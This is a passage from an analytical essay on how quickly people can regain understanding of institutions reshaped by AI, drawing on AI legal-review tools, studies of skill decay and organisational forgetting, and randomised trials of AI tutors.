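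The search saved years of work, but getting agreement took another 13 months. Supervisors adopted the ordinance in July 2026, and it ended about 140 reports, according to the San Francisco Public Press. By then it was about 360 pages long. The board's clerk said she could not review and summarise it accurately in the two days she had, and would send such bills back to be divided into "bite-sized ordinances". Mission Local (2026) reports that Myrna Melgar, one of the four supervisors who voted against the ordinance, had used the AI model Claude to work out what it changed.

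Some of the reports also showed the public what the city does. The ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Supervisors restored other reports, including data on domestic violence, only after objections in the last two weeks. A tool that counts reporting duties can't identify which reports people will need.

Error rates vary widely among such tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Government lawyers had supplied the answers in an annual survey that takes them more than six months.

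| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| STARA | 83% |
| STARA, after correcting the lawyers' omissions | 92% |

The last row is the most interesting because the researchers found that many of STARA's apparent errors were laws the lawyers had missed, including schemes in five states to help unemployed people start a business. So part of the understanding gap existed before AI, even in a field that specialists survey every year. But the comparison favors STARA, because the team includes some of its developers and did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way. Even with the corrections, STARA missed about one in nine of the provisions it should have found. Newer models will probably do better.

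Scores may depend on how the law is drafted as well as on the model. In an earlier test of general-purpose models, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) found scores ranging from 0.52 for Virginia's code to 0.81 for Arkansas's, where 1 is perfect.

Federal officials have tried to go much faster. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up under President Trump, planned to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks, and that a housing official found several errors. A former Labor Department source told FedScoop that a language model could not make reasoned judgments about whether a rule exceeds the powers Congress gave an agency. The Treasury has since reported a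 tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the paperwork, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

San Francisco's departments could at least say which reports they used. A tool that processes a regulation has the text but no information about the accident that prompted it.

A narrower use of AI is easier to check. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used language models to translate parts of the US tax code into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. An ordinary program then searched those rules for contradictions and gave the same answer every time. People can inspect the translation line by line. The method would not have caught the error in South Africa's deposit rule, because the rule was consistent.

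### Design choices and their costs

Reformers have several ways to make an institution easier to follow, and all of them cost something in efficiency.

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless somebody renews it, so someone has to explain from time to time why the rule exists. An expiry date would have ended the newspaper-rack report without any AI. But renewal takes legislators' time, and they may renew rules in bulk without reading them. Expiry is also dangerous when nobody has a full list of the rules. In 2022 the British government proposed that most laws inherited from the European Union should lapse at the end of 2023. Its count of those laws then rose from about 2,400 to more than 4,800 as officials found more. The government gave up the plan and named about 600 laws to repeal instead.

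Dividing an institution into separate modules lets people understand, repair or close one part without mastering the rest. Since 2019, for example, large British banks have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits in a separate subsidiary. This duplicates management and stops the group from moving some of its money to where it would earn most. Modules also fail where they connect to each other. Each American exchange worked by rules that its own staff could explain, but the flash crash spread through the connections between exchanges. The tax drafters made a similar mistake when they split the rules on rental businesses between two Acts, so accountants had to read both.

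Common identifiers let investigators join records that different organisations keep. The codes are cheap to issue, but changing thousands of firms' computer systems to use them is expensive, and they are of little use until nearly everyone has one. A code attached to every transaction a person makes also helps thieves and officials who want to pry. Investigators can use identifiers to find out who did something, but not why they did it.

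A duty to give reasons makes officials commit to an explanation that a court or a claimant can challenge. It also slows decisions and tends to produce long documents. Since 1946, American law has required agencies to give a "concise general statement" of the purpose of each rule, but agencies that expect a lawsuit now sometimes write hundreds of pages. AI will let them produce such pages with almost no effort, so length will no longer show that anyone thought about the decision. A later section covers experiments on whether explanations help the people who read them. Officials could include a forecast in their reasons, such as how many claimants a new rule will disqualify, and publish the result a year later, which would make the duty harder to satisfy with padding.

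The crudest reform is to limit complexity directly. The international agreement on how much capital banks must hold grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in 2012 that a simple ratio of capital to total assets had predicted which large banks would fail in the financial crisis better than the elaborate risk-weighted measure had. Regulators added a minimum for the simple ratio but kept the risk-weighted measure, because a bank that faces only the simple rule has a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones. Caps on the number of rules are easier to evade, since a long rule still counts as one, as San Francisco's 360-page ordinance did.

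These features cost far less to build in at the start than to add later. The audit trail took so long partly because exchanges and brokers already had incompatible systems and settled ways of working, and partly because they disagreed about who should pay. AI could convert the old systems much faster, but it would not settle who should pay. An office that AI redesigns during a burst could have common codes and expiry dates from its first day, if somebody demands them before the new system has owners who prefer it to be opaque.

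## Field studies: how quickly lost expertise is rebuilt

San Francisco's departments could identify the reports they still needed because they had staff who used them. After several years of leaving the work to AI, an office might have nobody who could do this. Part of the understanding gap after a burst of change would be knowledge people once had and lost. Researchers have measured such losses in typists, doctors, aircraft plants and universities. Because somebody once had the knowledge in all these cases, the recovery times are a poor guide to institutions that only AI has ever run.

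### How fast people forget

Psychologists usually measure forgetting by training people, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their findings in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the original group.

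| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | none | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.0 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.5 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.9 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.7 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.4 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.0 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3 |

The losses do not grow steadily, and the figures for the longest gaps come from very few studies. The steep loss in the first week is partly due to the choice of tasks, which included memory exercises such as learning nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy then fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week and by 1.12 after six months to a year.

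Some skills fade faster than others. In the 1998 data, people lost about three times as much on tasks scored for accuracy as on tasks scored for speed, so someone returning to a job may be nearly as quick as before but make more mistakes. Earlier reviews also found that people keep know-how better than facts, so a caseworker would presumably forget the exceptions to a rule before she forgot how to work through a file.

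Tatel's own analysis covers far more studies. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results and estimates that people who don't practice regularly lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. In the dissertation, the gains disappeared entirely after one to two and a half years. These are averages over very different tasks. The length of the gap without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy, so a particular skill might last much longer than the average or vanish much sooner. People may also retain more from training for real jobs. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear link to the length of the gap, though no gap was longer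 than six months.

The earlier learning model assumed that people forget 5 percent of what they understand each year. That looks far too low for a skill nobody uses. If people forgot half of what they understood each year and learned a tenth of what they didn't yet understand, they would never understand more than about 13 percent of their society, even if change stopped completely. This is too pessimistic for a whole society, because somebody keeps using most skills, and because most of these experiments tested manual skills rather than the ability to explain things. But the model's results are very sensitive to the rate of forgetting.

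Relearning is quicker than learning from scratch. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, then retrained for 11 days. Another psychologist, Hill, tested his typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. According to Tatel, such experimenters could not at first match their old performance, but they regained it in less time than they originally needed. They mostly tested themselves or a colleague, so the samples are tiny.

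Larger experiments give more mixed results on how much the original training helps. A review by MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation, describes one with 538 students in which those who had trained longer needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. In a second experiment, students practised following a moving target for either one hour or eight, and the two groups performed equally well two years later.

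People who once understood an institution should therefore have a higher catch-up rate than people who never did. But once the experienced staff retire, their replacements have to learn everything for the first time, so a society has at most a few decades to benefit from relearning.

### Doctors who work with AI

People in offices that use AI seldom stop working altogether, but handling cases with a machine's help may make them worse at handling cases alone. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues brought this possibility to wide notice. It looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

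In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues studied only those done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the system arrived and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

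The comparison cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because the two groups of patients differed and it is unclear whether patients were chosen at random for examinations without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences. The later group also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have hidden a loss of skill. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

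Workload is another possible explanation. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London. He points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they might simply have changed their habits. A separate eye-tracking study offers some support for that idea. Doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was running, and they may have kept looking that way after it was switched off.

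If habit is the explanation, performance should recover soon after doctors stop using the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

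| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than it had at the start. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other patients when they were tested without it.

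The Norwegian result is encouraging but not conclusive. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) also found no decline in doctors' performance without AI over three years at a Japanese centre, and the better doctors kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary improvement over three years could hide a loss of skill.

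In October 2026, Sánchez reviewed AI's effects on doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and treated the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirming. Doctors also have an unusual safeguard, because laboratories examine the tissue they remove. An appeals referee who came to rely on AI-drafted rulings could get worse for years before anyone had data showing the decline.

### What aircraft and ships reveal about firms

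A firm can lose expertise even if no worker forgets anything, because experienced people leave and newcomers replace them. Economists cannot measure this expertise directly, so they infer it from how much labour each product takes to make.

The method starts from the learning curve, which the engineer T. P. Wright described for aircraft in 1936:

L = aE<sup>−b</sup>

Here L is the labour needed to build one more aircraft, E is experience, measured as the number already built, and a and b are constants. Wright found that each doubling of experience cut labour by about 20 percent, which makes b about 0.32. To allow for forgetting, economists assume that some share of experience, d, disappears each year:

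E next year = (1 − d)E + aircraft built this year

They then look for the value of d that best fits the firm's records. Suppose a plant has built 100 aircraft and builds only 10 more the next year. If it loses none of its experience, E rises to 110 and the next aircraft takes about 3 percent less labour. If it loses 40 percent of its experience a year, E falls to 70 and the next aircraft takes about 12 percent more.

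When production is steady, fast learning with some forgetting leads to much the same costs as slower learning with none, so the two are hard to tell apart. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) therefore studied the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner whose production rate varied widely. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates from 4 to 42 a year. The 112th, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of Lockheed's labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours per aircraft rose again, even though Lockheed's total output kept growing. Benkard estimated that the firm lost nearly 40 percent of its experience each year.

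Hours per aircraft reached their later peak in 1980, when output was high again. Benkard therefore doubted that the cause was Lockheed keeping idle workers on during the slump, since hours should then have peaked when output was lowest. A new model with a shorter fuselage accounted for some of the increase in hours, because experience with the older models only partly carried over. Union rules probably made the loss of expertise worse. Senior workers could displace junior colleagues during layoffs and claim better posts as they opened, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

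Evidence from strikes suggests that the loss of expertise depends on who stays. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners, which found that costs rose slightly around a strike and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line, so some people at the plant were still practising the work. The research presents this as a reason to doubt organisational forgetting, but the finding is compatible with it, because strikers come back with their skills, whereas many of the workers Lockheed laid off in a slump did not return.

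The best-known evidence has held up less well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) recounts how 16 American shipyards delivered 2,699 cargo ships of one standard design, the Liberty ship, in about four years during the Second World War. Linda Argote and colleagues concluded in 1990 that the yards had forgotten much of what they learned. Thompson went back to the original records in the National Archives, and the published version of his paper (2001) showed that some of the apparent learning was really new equipment and some of the rest came from building worse ships. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) allowed for changes in what the yards were building and found much less forgetting than earlier studies, at a rate that "may well be zero".

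These disputes make it unwise to use any firm's forgetting rate in a model of a whole society. They also expose a weakness in the method that would be worse in an office, where output is harder to count than ships. A ministry whose cases get more complicated each year could appear to be forgetting when it was only doing harder work.

### Fogbank

Sometimes a whole organisation loses a skill and has to rebuild it. In the 1980s the US government made a classified material, known as Fogbank, for the W76 nuclear warhead. About two decades later it needed more to refurbish the warheads. In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effort to make it again.

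According to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed*, the agency responsible for the warheads "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Experts had to search through the few records that existed.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. In September the agency made the problem one of its highest priorities, but that effort also failed. About a year later the engineers had a working method. The first refurbished warhead had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the agency had spent $69 million on the problem.

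The $69 million paid to recover a single process, and the work had the support of a well-funded agency and an impatient customer, the Navy. The engineers could also test each batch. A benefits office that had lost the ability to calculate payments would have to recover thousands of rules, with no equivalent way to test whether it had them right.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the audit showed bad management, not a shortage of expertise. The GAO's findings partly support this, since the agency had recognised Fogbank as a serious risk and drawn up a plan for it, but did not carry the plan out effectively. But bad management and lost knowledge are hard to separate here, because managers are responsible for keeping records and training successors. The case does not show how far good records can replace people, because the agency was short of both.

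### German science and Chinese law

Nazi Germany provides a harsher test of whether people or equipment matter more. From 1933 the regime dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from the universities, and some departments lost many while others lost none. Allied bombing during the war then destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the two kinds of loss affected departments' output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10 percent of its facilities.

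The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists did not, and the damage was greatest in departments that had lost the best ones. The effects were still visible about fifty years later. Waldinger told the research-data company Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run". The difference is probably largely because strong scientists attract and train other strong scientists, whereas a university can hire builders from anywhere to rebuild a laboratory.

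The comparison is persuasive because neither the bombs nor the racial laws depended on how well a department was doing. However, it measures research output rather than understanding. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the knowledge their departments lost still existed elsewhere, and German students could still read the journals. Much of today's research also depends on equipment that is far more expensive to replace.

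China's legal profession is a closer parallel to rebuilding an institution across a whole country. China had about 3,000 lawyers in 1957, when a political campaign began to drive them out of work. The government abolished the Ministry of Justice in 1959, and by the 1970s hardly anybody practised law. After the government restored the ministry in 1979, the number of lawyers passed its 1957 level within a few years and reached 100,000 by about 2000.

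China's legal profession took longer to regain competence than numbers. Many judges in the 1980s were former soldiers with no legal training, and China did not introduce a single qualifying examination for judges, prosecutors and lawyers until 2002, about 23 years after it reopened the justice ministry. It took this long even though China could draw on older jurists who had survived the campaigns and on the laws of other countries. However, the country was also building a much larger legal system than the one it had destroyed.

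### Fast and slow recoveries

These cases measure different things, so the times are comparable only roughly.

| Level | What people lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Typing, after two years without practice | Days or weeks of retraining |
| Doctors | Possibly some ability to find growths without AI | No loss detectable after AI was gone |
| A plant with its supervisors still at work | Its usual workforce, during a strike | Soon after the strike |
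| A plant after layoffs | Some of its experience with the L-1011 | Labour per aircraft still high about five years after its low point |
| A government agency | One manufacturing process, about two decades out of use | About 18 months after the first tentative method |
| A national profession | Nearly all practising lawyers | A few years for numbers, about 23 for a common standard |
| University departments | Buildings | No lasting effect |
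| University departments | Leading scientists | Incomplete after about 50 years |

In every quick recovery, there were people available who could still do the work or had once done it. This mattered more than size, since a German department was much smaller than an aircraft plant but recovered more slowly. Written records help, but mostly when someone can tell which details matter, as the foreign instructors could in Meiji Japan. Understanding of software that AI wrote and no programmer ever read would be harder to rebuild than knowledge of Fogbank, because there would be no retired experts to consult. AI tutors may shorten newcomers' training, but someone still has to know whether the tutor is right.

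People also relearn faster when they find out quickly what they got wrong. A typist sees a wrong letter at once, but a referee may learn of a bad ruling only if the claimant appeals again. Offices could provide this feedback by giving staff old cases whose outcomes are known, much as Nevada did to test its drafting tool. Old cases are useful only while the rules remain similar, so an office would need new cases after each major change.

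The last requirement is that somebody wants the skill. Lockheed had orders to fill, the Navy was waiting for its warheads, and China needed lawyers once it began trading with the rest of the world. Nobody had needed Fogbank for about two decades, and the people who could make it left during that time. An office could lose its skilled people the same way once AI does their work.

Armies keep reservists for skills they hope not to need, but are still unsure how much refresher training reservists require. For a benefits office, one week a year with the AI switched off may be too little. If staff lose half their gains in accuracy within six or seven months, they would spend much of each year well below the standard needed in an emergency. Spreading the same number of days over shorter sessions every month or two would probably preserve more of the skill.

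## Controlled trials: how much AI tutors speed up learning

Newcomers who replace a generation of retired experts have to learn the work from the beginning. In the learning model, tripling the catch-up rate cuts the recovery time by two thirds. The strongest evidence that software can speed up training this much comes from a US Navy project that predates language models.

### The Digital Tutor

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Digital Tutor, a 16-week computer course meant to turn new recruits into expert network technicians. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) compared 12 Digital Tutor graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years' experience and whose commanders considered them especially capable.

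For two and a half days, teams of three tried to repair faults modelled on ones that ships' own technicians had been unable to fix. According to figures quoted by ZME Science, the tutor's graduates solved 104 problems, the experienced technicians 52 and the classroom graduates 33. The tutor's graduates also beat the experienced technicians by 3.1 standard deviations on a written knowledge test. They did worse than the experienced technicians only in network security, by about one standard deviation, but with four teams in each group this could be chance.

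The weak result in security probably reflects how the developers built the tutor. They auditioned specialists, hired 24 who were good at both their subject and one-to-one teaching, and had them teach recruits in person for nearly the whole course. This took about half the budget. The developers recorded the sessions and turned them into software with the teachers' help. But the main security expert was called away early, and recruits learned much of that subject from lectures.

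In the finished course, recruits worked on real Navy software while the tutor followed their steps, inferred what they had misunderstood and chose the next problem. It questioned right answers as well as wrong ones and rarely gave answers. Recruits who finished early got harder problems. Navy instructors helped when the tutor got stuck and ran a daily two-hour study session.

*An Analysis of Personalized Learning Systems for Navy Training and Education Settings* (Robbins, 2016), a thesis by a Navy commander, expresses doubt that 16 weeks with the tutor could replace a decade of experience. Recruits straight out of training are used to tests, while technicians at sea often specialise in a few of the tasks that the exercises covered. The thesis also describes a 2016 Navy survey that asked 117 recent graduates and their supervisors about 33 tasks. At the time, the course that included the tutor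 took 27 weeks and the traditional course took 37. Supervisors rated the tutor's graduates worse than traditional graduates on four tasks and no different on the other 29. The supervisors knew which course each sailor had taken, so prejudice may have affected their ratings, but they were judging real work, which the earlier tests only simulated.

The survey report put the cost at $88,000 per student, compared with $56,000 for the traditional course. Robbins estimated that getting each sailor to work ten weeks sooner was worth about $10,000, or a third of the extra cost. Fletcher and Morrison had concluded that the classroom route cost 62 percent more, but they included the cost of seven years of work at sea that they thought its graduates would need to catch up. Development was expensive too. Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, quotes a report that Acuitus, the company that apparently built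 it, received more than $50 million from US agencies, though some of that may have been for other work.

Participants at a 2017 Institute for Defense Analyses workshop judged digital tutors ready for wider use, but few organisations copied this one. A training school would have had to pay immediately for benefits that went to other parts of the Navy years later, and the Navy's own survey gave the school little reason to do so. In Matuschak's judgment, the published descriptions of the design lack the detail outsiders would need to build their own version. Each new subject would also have needed its own team of expert tutors.

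### Tutors built on language models

Language models remove the last of those obstacles for any subject that people have written about at length. For *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the company Handshake AI gave 13 AI tutors little more than two prompts and had them prepare students for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. In summer 2026, Handshake randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated educational videos.

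AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, the gain was statistically equivalent to that from human tutoring, though the trial did not establish this for the verbal questions alone. The cheapest model matched the human tutors for about seven cents a session, while a human tutor might charge $75 an hour. But students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later. The comparison group also did no studying, so the result overstates what a tutor adds to an hour with a good book.

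A British trial tested LearnLM, a family of Google models designed for teaching, on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, the AI drafted messages about the pupils' maths mistakes, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the pupil saw it. In other sessions, chosen at random, pupils chatted with a human tutor or got ready-made hints. Eedi, which runs the platform used in the trial, reports that pupils corrected their mistakes 93.0 percent of the time with the supervised AI and 91.2 percent with a human tutor alone.

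The LearnLM pupils were also 5.5 percentage points more likely than those with a human tutor to solve a new problem on the next topic. A person checked every message in this trial, so it tested the AI and a human working together. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* registers a larger follow-up that builds on this gain. The follow-up will test the AI on 1,525 pupils over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

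The largest gains from a language model came in a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. With the tutor, students learned about twice as much and typically took 49 minutes instead of 60. The effect was 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. The instructors had designed the lessons carefully and given the AI worked solutions, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

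*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, run by the World Bank in Nigeria. Secondary school pupils used Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme. Those pupils had no extra classes, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of extra lessons with a teacher.

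Learning rates are easier to estimate when study time is fixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the computer rooms could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though the evidence for this smaller lead is weaker.

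More of the students with AI broke the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies of AI and learning and got 0.19 standard deviations. This is a good result, since the typical educational intervention tested in randomised trials achieves about 0.10, but it is far below the Digital Tutor's 3.1.

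Gains measured in a laboratory also carry over to schools only if pupils use the tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 pupils. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, though this may be because they were keener on maths. Half is an unusually high share, since by a common rule of thumb only about 5 percent of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

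### When help replaces effort

Pupils usually do better work while they have AI, but results are mixed when they have to work without it, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research on schools. The best-known example is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a guarded version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or only their books. In practice sessions, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books, and students with the guarded version scored 127 percent higher.

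But on an exam without AI, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books. Students who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the book group, so the hints prevented the harm, though their extra success in practice did not measurably improve their exam scores.

Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. On a quiz about the library afterward, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and those without one averaged 67 percent. The assistant hardly sped up the tasks. Programmers who asked it to explain its code scored higher than those who left the writing or debugging to it.

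The longest of these trials had one of the worst results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI tutor to their courses for a semester. Among 2,379 students, those with the tutor got grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students taking the same course without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Activity on the university's course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have drawn students away from exercises that would have taught them more. The trial randomised only 30 instructors, and grades depend partly on who marks the work, but the fall in activity is too large to dismiss.

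Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results with a model in which students divide their effort between reading and writing. An AI that explains things makes each minute of reading more productive, so students learn more and have a reason to read more. If the AI writes the essay instead, it removes much of the reward for working, so students put less effort into both reading and writing. Most people can use the same chatbot for either purpose.

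Of the Middlebury students who used AI, 61 percent used it only to help them work, 9 percent used it only to do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. The few who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote unaided, they had lost that entire lead. Those students chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways, but randomised evidence points in the same direction. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, with hints, guidance or compulsory notes. In four of them, this raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

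The Digital Tutor's developers had applied the same principle by making it withhold answers. Withholding answers is easier in a classroom than in a benefits office, where a caseworker with forty files to clear has good reason to ask for the answer and move on. She may also not notice what she is failing to learn. Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their second-session score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect.

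Experience may matter as well. In a trial by Autor and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the version of the learning model in which people learn faster the more they already understand. It also suggests that an office staffed by newcomers would learn less from such a tool.

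### From test scores to a catch-up rate

These results can be converted very roughly into a catch-up rate, φ. Suppose people close 10 percent of the understanding gap each year without AI (φ = 0.10) and spend just as much time learning once they have it. If they learn m times as much in that time, φ rises to 0.10m. At Middlebury, a session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations and access to AI added 0.28, so

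m = (1.02 + 0.28) / 1.02 ≈ 1.3

The other studies' average effect of 0.19 implies that students learned about 1.2 times as fast with AI, if their lessons taught as much as Middlebury's did. Shen and Tamkin's programmers scored 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without it, so those with AI learned 0.75 times as fast, assuming they would all have scored nothing before the tasks. Harvard's students learned twice as much in 49 minutes with an AI tutor as in 60 minutes without one, or 2.4 times as fast.

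The Digital Tutor gives two estimates of m. If the Navy's supervisors were right that its graduates were at best equal to the others, those graduates learned in 27 weeks at most what the others learned in 37, so m is at most 1.4. Fletcher and Morrison's comparison of 16 weeks with 35 gives at least 2.2, because their tutored recruits also scored higher. Comparing 16 weeks with 9.6 years would give about 30, but technicians at sea spend most of their time working instead of studying.

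The last column of the table shows how long recovery takes in the first version of the learning model if change stops after a ten-year burst and people start using the tutors only then. Without the tutors, recovery takes 13.5 years.

| Evidence | m | φ | Years to regain 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers with an AI assistant | 0.75 | 0.075 | 18 |
| Average of 14 studies | 1.2 | 0.12 | 11 |
| Undergraduates at Middlebury | 1.3 | 0.13 | 10.5 |
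| Digital Tutor, Navy survey | at most 1.4 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Digital Tutor, Fletcher and Morrison's tests | at least 2.2 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Harvard physics tutor | 2.4 | 0.24 | 5.5 |

Given today's evidence, a reasonable range for φ is 0.12 to 0.14, which would shorten the recovery by about three years. Excellent courses might raise φ to 0.24, and it could fall below 0.10 for people who let AI do their thinking.

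None of this comes close to the tenfold gain people would need to keep up during the burst itself. If the burst never ended, they would settle at 41 percent with a φ of 0.14, compared with 33 percent without tutors.

The quality of the tutor could matter much more in the version where learning depends on existing understanding. In that version, understanding would fall towards zero unless φ rose from 0.12 to above 0.20, the rate of change, which requires an m of about 1.7. Ordinary chatbots fall short of that, but the best results for the Digital Tutor and at Harvard exceed it. With an m of 2.2, understanding would settle at about 24 percent.

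The weakest step in this conversion is extrapolating from one lesson to a year. Part of what people learn in an afternoon fades within a week, with or without AI, and the Maryland students did less coursework once they had a tutor. Low use would also lower the average gain. If a tutor raises learning by 30 percent but only half of the people use it, the average gain is 15 percent. Standard deviations are also an awkward unit to divide, because they depend on how much a particular group of students varies.

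Cheap tutors also do little to close the understanding gap if everyone studies the same thing. Once a few people have learned a tax rule, teaching it to a million more does not shrink the gap further, so learners would have to divide up the material.

Better models could raise these numbers. Middlebury's students used GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. But in *StudentBench* a small, cheap model taught as well as human experts, which suggests that the learner may limit progress in a one-hour lesson more than the tutor does. Longer trials would show whether the strongest models produce more learning over months. Research on AI in schools is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies able to show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review.

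### Testing tutors on a changed institution

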